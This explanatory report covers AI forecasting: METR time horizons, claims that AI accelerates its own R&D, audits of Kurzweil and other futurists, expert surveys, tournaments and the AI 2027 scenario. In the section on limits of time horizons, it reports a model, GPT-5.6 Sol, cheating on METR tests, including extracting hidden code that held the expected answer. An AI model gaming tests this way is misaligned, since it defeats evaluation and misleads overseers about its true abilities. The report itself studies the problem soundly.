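| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

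The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The Astra figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. METR changed its set of tasks twice in this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Time horizons have been growing faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period but 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for which Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her own forecast to 24 hours to allow for the possibility that the recent pace was faster, but by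 March she thought even that was much too low.

### Demanding 80% success

An AI system that fails half the time is not much use without supervision, so METR also reports the horizon at 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost the same rate. According to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured GPT-5's horizon as 25 minutes at 80% success and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

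A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, had mixed results on another third and always failed at the rest, so running it again would not have helped with those.

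Many jobs require much higher reliability than 80%, and at those levels the estimated time horizon depends on the choice of curve. If METR's curve for GPT-5 held at higher success rates, the model's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, which would make GPT-5's 99% horizon about two minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and the result would be too sensitive to the method.

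### From one hour to one month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often become productive after about that long. Going from one hour to 167 takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings, or 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 30 months if it doubles every four. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 12 minutes at 80%, so reaching a month at 80% takes 9.7 doublings.

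| Success rate required | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52 months | 30 months |
| 80% | 68 months | 39 months |

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster recent pace continued. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, reaching one month would take two more doublings, which would last until spring 2027 at the latest rate or late 2027 at the original one.

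A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth more impressive, since it has all been in the harder range, but some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked.

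### Limits of the time horizon

METR itself has published many of the reasons for caution. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could do nearly all the tasks it then used. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only five of the 31 long tasks in that set had times measured from human attempts, and the other times were estimates.

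Cheating added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all the tasks equally shifts the whole trend line up or down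 without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which cannot be ruled out from the public data.

Even if the trend is reliable, the horizon may not measure what employers or AGI researchers care about. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, although performance on those had improved at a similar rate.

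How long a person takes on a task depends on how well they know the job. On some tasks from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work for a newcomer than for an experienced employee, who might finish the same task in an hour or two.

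This may explain part of a large gap that the writer Ramez Naam found between such forecasts and data from AI companies. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the 80% horizons implied by METR's trend with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing. That would be a bigger problem for the forecasts, because horizons on real work would then be growing more slowly than the trend, not just following it with a fixed delay. His evidence for this covers only June to October, and the implied horizons are reconstructed from another index, not measured by METR.

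Two other tests also found weaknesses in work that a computer cannot easily check. METR's November update asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

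*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, explains why a goal can remain as far away as before despite a steady trend. Some problems reveal their full difficulty only as people work on them. Self-driving cars had to stay in their lanes before anyone could learn how they would cope with emergency crews, wet concrete or pranksters who put traffic cones on their hoods. The essay predicted that AGI would take decades for the same reason. The argument is a good warning against reading a date off a chart, but it can be used to defend any forecast of slow progress unless its supporters say which difficulties they expect next.

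### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Trends in AI could bend upwards if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. The evidence from two leading companies conflicts. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code.

The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its main finding, which is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot properly check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR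 had found most informative. METR added that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

Both reports could be right about their own companies. DeepMind's steady index is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each further point on the index may be harder to gain than the last. If so, progress would have slowed without extra help, which AI may have supplied. An index can show whether progress is accelerating, but separating AI's contribution from that of money and chips requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

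### Kurzweil's law and the test of altered history

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a far more ambitious trend. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he argued that evolution and technology both speed up because each stage produces tools that help create the next. He used the law to explain the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing, and a broader version covered the history of the universe.

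Armstrong and colleagues test such claims with a "counterfactual resiliency check", in which they ask whether the trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. If small accidents could easily have broken the trend, it cannot be a law that governs events.

Kurzweil's law fails as an account of evolution and history. A meteor or a nearby burst of gamma rays could have delayed complex life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have begun a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Anyone who believes the law fixed the pace of evolution and history has to reject much of what biologists and historians accept. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and they call it a literary device rather than a valid scientific theory.

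They keep the part about computing because it is hard to imagine a technological civilisation surviving the past fifty years without rapid, regular improvement in computers. The trend had already continued through several changes of technology, so the failure of any one invention would probably not have stopped it. The check did reveal a possible hidden condition, since some people argue that Soviet computers did not follow Moore's law and that the law needs a free market.

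The check helps find such conditions, but its results depend on which changes to history seem small. It also cannot detect a future physical limit. A trend that has been robust for fifty years may still end when engineers cannot make transistors any smaller.

METR's trend would do worse on this check than Moore's law. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successful attempts at problems. The doubling time might well have been different if researchers had made this work two years later or investors had been less willing to fund it. Scaling laws are more robust, because a delay in buying chips would change when a model reached a given loss but not how much computing power it needed.

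### Effort and insight

Forecasts based on Moore's law usually assume that AI will follow once computers are powerful enough. Armstrong and colleagues say this treats AI as a matter of "grind", meaning work that will succeed if people put in enough labour and money. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, and Moore's law is so regular partly because it averages the work of many engineers. Other problems need insight, a new idea that no amount of routine work is sure to produce, and nobody can predict when it will come. Armstrong and colleagues thought whole brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI for which anyone had made a convincing case that grind would be enough.

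They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. They asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would solve it. If building AI was similarly difficult, they argued, forecasts of its date should have much wider margins of error.

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). No readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable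 travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

The proof is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues said, since they claimed that the date of a solution was unpredictable, not that the problem was unsolvable. But it does make effort and insight harder to separate. A company can now pay for a machine to try huge numbers of ideas while a proof checker rejects the bad ones, so some insights may come from what looks like routine effort.

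The Riemann proof took more than brute force, however, because someone still had to judge where to look. By Alpöge's account, he first directed the work at an easier version of the mathematics, then at another version in which two ideas could perhaps be combined. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end.

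If AI systems keep solving famous problems, the average rate of new insights may become predictable, as engineering progress did under Moore's law. A forecaster could fix a list of open problems and count how many are solved each year without knowing which will be next. The range of plausible dates for AGI would then extend earlier, because machines might supply ideas that people would have needed decades to find. But mathematics suits this method unusually well, since a computer can check a proof at once. In ageing research, even if a machine produced the right idea tomorrow, a trial to confirm it would still take years.

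## Scored predictions, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A trend line gives a date for some future achievement, and once that date has passed, anyone can check whether the forecast was right. People have been predicting thinking machines and much longer lives for decades, so many of their dates have already passed. Several researchers have scored these old predictions, and others collect new ones from experts and practised forecasters so that someone can score them later.

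### How to score a forecast

Forecasters have to fix the wording of a prediction before they know the outcome. Nathan Benaich, an investor, publishes predictions for the next twelve months in the *State of AI Report* each autumn and grades them a year later. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Benaich marked two of his ten predictions from 2025 correct, five partly correct and three wrong. If a prediction has several conditions, he counts all of them, not just the easiest. But the last of his nine new predictions is only "AGI 2027", with no definition, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could look at the same systems and both claim to have been right.

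The judges should be people who did not make the predictions and have nothing to gain from the result. If several judges grade each prediction separately, their disagreements show which predictions were too vague to grade.

Anyone judging a forecaster's score also has to allow for easy predictions. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who graded him for *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong's 2013 audit, marked the first statement false and the second true, and noted in the discussion of the audit that this gave Kurzweil half marks for a wrong guess about roads. Another reader pointed out that a forecaster can split one prediction of faster computers into several about laptops, supercomputers and so on, which will nearly all succeed or fail together.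 The fairest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

The Brier score is the usual measure of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it happens, the score is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, close to the worst possible. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

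A forecaster can be right to say 2% and still score 0.96 on that forecast, because events with a 2% chance should happen about once in fifty times. Suppose someone gives fifty events a 2% chance each and one of them happens. The average score is (0.96 + 49 × 0.0004) ÷ 50, or about 0.02. A more cautious forecaster who said 20% each time would have averaged 0.05, which is worse.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

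Most of the older predictions about AI did not include probabilities. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) studied a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year.

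The predicted arrival dates for AI had a standard deviation of 26 years, even excluding dates after 2100, and did not converge over time. Armstrong and Sotala also checked two popular jokes about the field. The data did not support the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, but they did support the one that AI is always about twenty years away. Predictors chose dates 15 to 25 years ahead more often than any others.

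That distance suits a forecaster because it is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will remember the forecast. AI cannot have been twenty years away in both 1960 and 1990, so many of the early predictors were wrong.

The most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had a column for how each person had reached the prediction but none for whether the person was an expert. One of the eight possible entries was "expert authority", which apparently meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Sixty-two predictions had that label and 33 did not, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that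 Armstrong and Sotala reported. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups, because each had made several predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people actually did.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
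| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers resemble futurists more than they resemble other AI researchers. Expertise may have made them more optimistic, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it. The table can't show which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

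### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is the best test case among the transhumanists because he published long lists of predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which set out his law of accelerating returns, describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades.

For 2009, Armstrong divided the text into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. Most volunteers graded only some of the statements, so each statement got about three grades on average. A second group of volunteers, working separately, gave harsher grades. For 2019, Armstrong used 105 statements and 34 judges, most of whom graded the whole list.

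| Who judged | Year described | Statements | True or nearly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 108 | 94% (102) |
| Kurzweil, later count | 2009 | 147 | 86% (127) |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | About 24% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how he interprets his own predictions. In 2005 he told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 and that images would be written directly to the retina. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, reports that Kurzweil would defend such a claim by pointing to the chips in phones and tablets. But smartphones were already on sale in 2005, so by that standard computers had disappeared before he made the prediction. Kurzweil also counted his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as correct because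 some existed, and said that he had never claimed they would be common. Yet he had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he counted that as correct when they were still a niche product.

The volunteers had biases too. Many came from an online community with strong views about futurism, and some may not have known about products that already existed. Still, a forecaster is not a reliable judge of their own predictions if they find only one clear error in 108 statements and call that one a joke.

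The predictions for 2019 did much worse. The judges rated about half of them outright false. They were unanimous on five predictions, all rated false and all about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls. For example, Kurzweil expected a convincing artificial sense of touch over the whole body to be widely available. The judges gave their highest rating to the prediction that an underclass would still exist. They gave their second highest to a more impressive prediction, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

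Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he predicted the right events but dated them too early. Armstrong suggests grading the list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was a decade early, and in 2039, in case he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. This is a fair test if the defenders choose one of the two years now. But they cannot treat the dates as a detail, since Kurzweil says he began to study technological change because businesses often fail by getting the timing wrong.

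Kurzweil's record also varies by subject. One reader who graded the 2009 list thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. For example, speech recognition and live translation arrived late in the 2010s, and few people would have expected them from the technology of 1999. His record on longevity is poor. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, which would let people postpone death indefinitely. He based this on an existing gain of "almost a half a year every year", but the actual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. Good forecasts about phones are little help in judging such a claim, because human bodies do not improve as fast as computer chips.

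### Two audits of futurists

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that all of them had poor records. Kurzweil got 7% on the same list of predictions that his admirers say was 86% accurate. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and the most accurate futurist with enough clear predictions to grade, Patrick Dixon, got 10%. Luu blames the habits of applying one big idea to everything, knowing each subject only superficially, and never examining past mistakes.

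That same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached a milder verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned the research group Arb Research to search the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, for predictions. The group rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend to go on). The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those that the graders found ambiguous or nearly right.

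| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also expected three-dimensional television inside transparent cubes.

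Luu and Karnofsky mostly graded different people, and Kurzweil is the only futurist both discuss. Luu also counts near misses as misses, and would not have graded some statements that Arb Research marked correct, such as a prediction that something "may well" happen. If every ambiguous or nearly right prediction counts as a failure, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Both scores are still far above 10%, so strictness about near misses explains only part of the difference in their results.

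Luu also objects to how people read Armstrong's figures for 2019. About 12% of all the grades were "true", but only three of the 105 statements had an average grade that rounds to "true", which is a good reason not to say that 12% of Kurzweil's predictions came true. But averaging is not neutral either when judges disagree, because it also reduces the share of "false" results. About half of all grades were "false", but only 32 statements, or 30%, had an average that rounds to "false".

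Karnofsky and Luu also had different questions. Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether long-range forecasts are so hopeless that people should ignore them. For that purpose, getting nearly half of a set of hard questions right is good enough. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust. The better forecasters in Luu's audit knew their subjects deeply. One of them, the software engineer Steve Yegge, got about half of his 2004 predictions right. But Luu picked these forecasters from memory, so they were probably already known for being right. A reader can accept both conclusions, that futurists sometimes predict the distant future correctly and that nobody should risk money or health on a prediction because of who made it.

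### Scoring the sceptics

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, is as accountable for his forecasts as any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. Some say "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and some "not in my lifetime". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

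A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" comes true if nothing happens, and new technology is usually late, so a sceptic can collect many successes with such predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates. Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and he marked them all correct. The seventh, that weekly tourist flights to the edge of space would begin by 2026, failed. Brooks still deserves credit for the six, because many people thought him too gloomy in 2018. Some objected when he wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

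Brooks also judges himself, and some of his decisions are generous. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would appear between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a success. A strict judge would not, because language models are a form of deep learning. He has also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived but do not work as their makers promised. His main example is Waymo, whose taxis have no driver but get help from remote staff and from gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. His criticism is fair, since during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But a sceptic who can call a success incomplete after the fact can avoid being marked wrong, as Kurzweil can by calling a failure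 essentially correct. In one case Brooks avoided this problem by agreeing to count taxis with remote helpers towards his prediction about driverless services in fifty cities.

Other sceptics have done badly on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress that followed, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Fourteen months later OpenAI published its computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. Like Hubert Dreyfus before him, Marcus may be right about the weaknesses of current methods and still misjudge what they can achieve.

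### When experts judge well

The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and concluded that the quality of expert judgement depends largely on the task. Weather forecasters, for example, know how often they are right when they say there is a 70% chance of rain, while stockbrokers who pick shares generally do much worse. Armstrong and his co-authors applied Shanteau's conditions for good judgement to AI. The table applies them to two kinds of forecast.

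| Experts judge better when they | Date of AGI | Benchmark score in a year's time |
|---|---|---|
| Get quick feedback | No | Yes |
| Do the same kind of task repeatedly | No | Yes |
| Agree about what they are judging | No | Mostly |
| Can split the problem into parts | Only if they know what is missing | Mostly |
| Have objective methods to help them | Few | Yes, such as trend lines |

Predicting when AGI will arrive meets almost none of the conditions for reliable expert judgement, so people who know how to build AI systems are not necessarily good at it, though they may forecast next year's benchmark results well. Predicting when ageing will be cured has similar problems, and a researcher can spend a whole career on ageing without finding out whether an early forecast was right. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer predictions from explicit models to unaided judgement, because other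 people can at least examine a model's assumptions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys replace one expert's judgement with the median of hundreds or thousands. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has repeatedly asked researchers when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the median year for a 50% chance was 2061, as *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) recounts. In 2022 it was 2060, and in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047.

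The researchers also gave dates for the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median date in 2023 was 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The two dates should be nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by noting that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines *could* be built. More probably, "occupation" made the researchers think of nurses and judges, while "task" made them think of something smaller.

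The form of the question also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance of an AI milestone would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. Both questions ask about the same belief, but people tend to give later dates when the question supplies the year. A survey median therefore depends partly on the questionnaire, and a difference of a few years between two surveys means very little.

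In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered another survey. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd did little better, having given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86.

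The newest survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 to question the same experts and forecasters repeatedly. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as a person. The panel's median date was 2050, Lee reports. Because the earlier surveys asked different people and defined AGI differently, this result doesn't necessarily reverse the shift they found, although it appears to. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, who answer a different question again, moved their median date for the first general AI system from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

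The Forecasting Research Institute at first misdescribed what one LEAP question measured. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, which had experts estimate what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. Their answers predict the panel's opinion rather than give the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and equally certain that those members will be wrong. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its report.

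### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments give each participant a score, which most surveys do not. "Superforecasters" are people with unusually good scores on questions about world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a contest run by an American intelligence research agency. The best forecasters in that contest stayed accurate for several years, so luck cannot explain their results.

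Their skill has not carried over well to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated and forecast dangers to humanity and many shorter-term developments. One question was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups therefore scored badly on this question, with Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and a slightly better 0.84 for the experts.

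Todd found the same ranking when he checked forecasts against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most people on the LEAP panel expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, says he also underestimated progress. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025.

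He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. On a steady trend of this kind, the same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% also doubles it from 10% to 20%, rather than raising it from 10% to 12%.

The results were mixed. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes another survey, in which 421 people predicted around the start of 2025 how AI would perform by the end of that year. Their median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The survey's typical respondent was a junior AI professional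 who expected human-level machines by 2040. The respondents followed the field closely and were forecasting only a year ahead, which fits Shanteau's conditions.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. They meant it as the single most likely course of events, though their median forecast was later. The scenario is unusually easy to grade because it describes the intermediate steps.

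The scenario has done well so far. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites the authors' own estimate that events overall had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the first 16 months would have covered 11 to 14 months of the story. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

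Three months later they changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and on METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

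The authors are grading their own scenario, and the change depends heavily on a single estimate, for one company, that outsiders cannot properly check. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. That assumption is reasonable, but a slowdown would leave the forecast untested. The accurate revenue figures are weaker support than they seem, because a company can earn $65 billion from useful software that cannot replace its researchers.

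### From short-range records to long-range claims

A good short-range record shows that a forecaster understands how fast a field is moving. A long-range claim also depends on whether that pace will last and whether the work leads to the goal. Short-range questions hardly test either. Kurzweil's success rate fell from about 42% for predictions ten years ahead to about 24% for predictions twenty years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' forecasts of world events fell towards chance about five years out.

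Mistakes in short-range forecasts can be more informative than successes. If forecasters keep underestimating AI, they have probably misjudged its pace, so their dates for AGI are likely to be too late. The LEAP panel's median of 2050 is therefore somewhat suspect. But its errors on mathematics, programming and revenue count for less than the same number of unrelated mistakes, because faster progress in AI would cause all of them. The forecasters were right that the economy would change little, so someone who defines AGI by its economic effects has less reason to bring the date forward than someone who defines it by mental ability.

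Rival long-range forecasts are easiest to compare if they also disagree about the near future. *AI 2027* makes a near-term forecast that will have failed if, at the end of 2027, AI companies still depend on human researchers and nobody has slowed development. That failure would not confirm the panel's date of 2050, because AGI could still arrive in 2032.

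## Case histories of AI programmes

AI research is about seventy years old, long enough to compare what several programmes promised with what they delivered. The comparison is fair only if it starts from what people knew at the time. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people tend to see past events as inevitable, and even misremember their failed predictions as correct.

### The Dartmouth proposal

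In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten people would spend two months on a subject the four called artificial intelligence. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these aims by the end of the summer.

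Armstrong and colleagues think a fair assessor in 1955 would have trusted the Dartmouth proposal. Its proposers included Shannon, who had founded information theory, and Rochester, who had designed the 701, IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. The proposal split the problem into parts and noted that exhaustive search was inefficient. Computers could already do calculations that had required very able people, so nobody had much reason to suspect understanding an English sentence would be harder. But there were some warning signs. The 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume most of the brain's activity was wasted. The early successes might also have come from the easiest problems.

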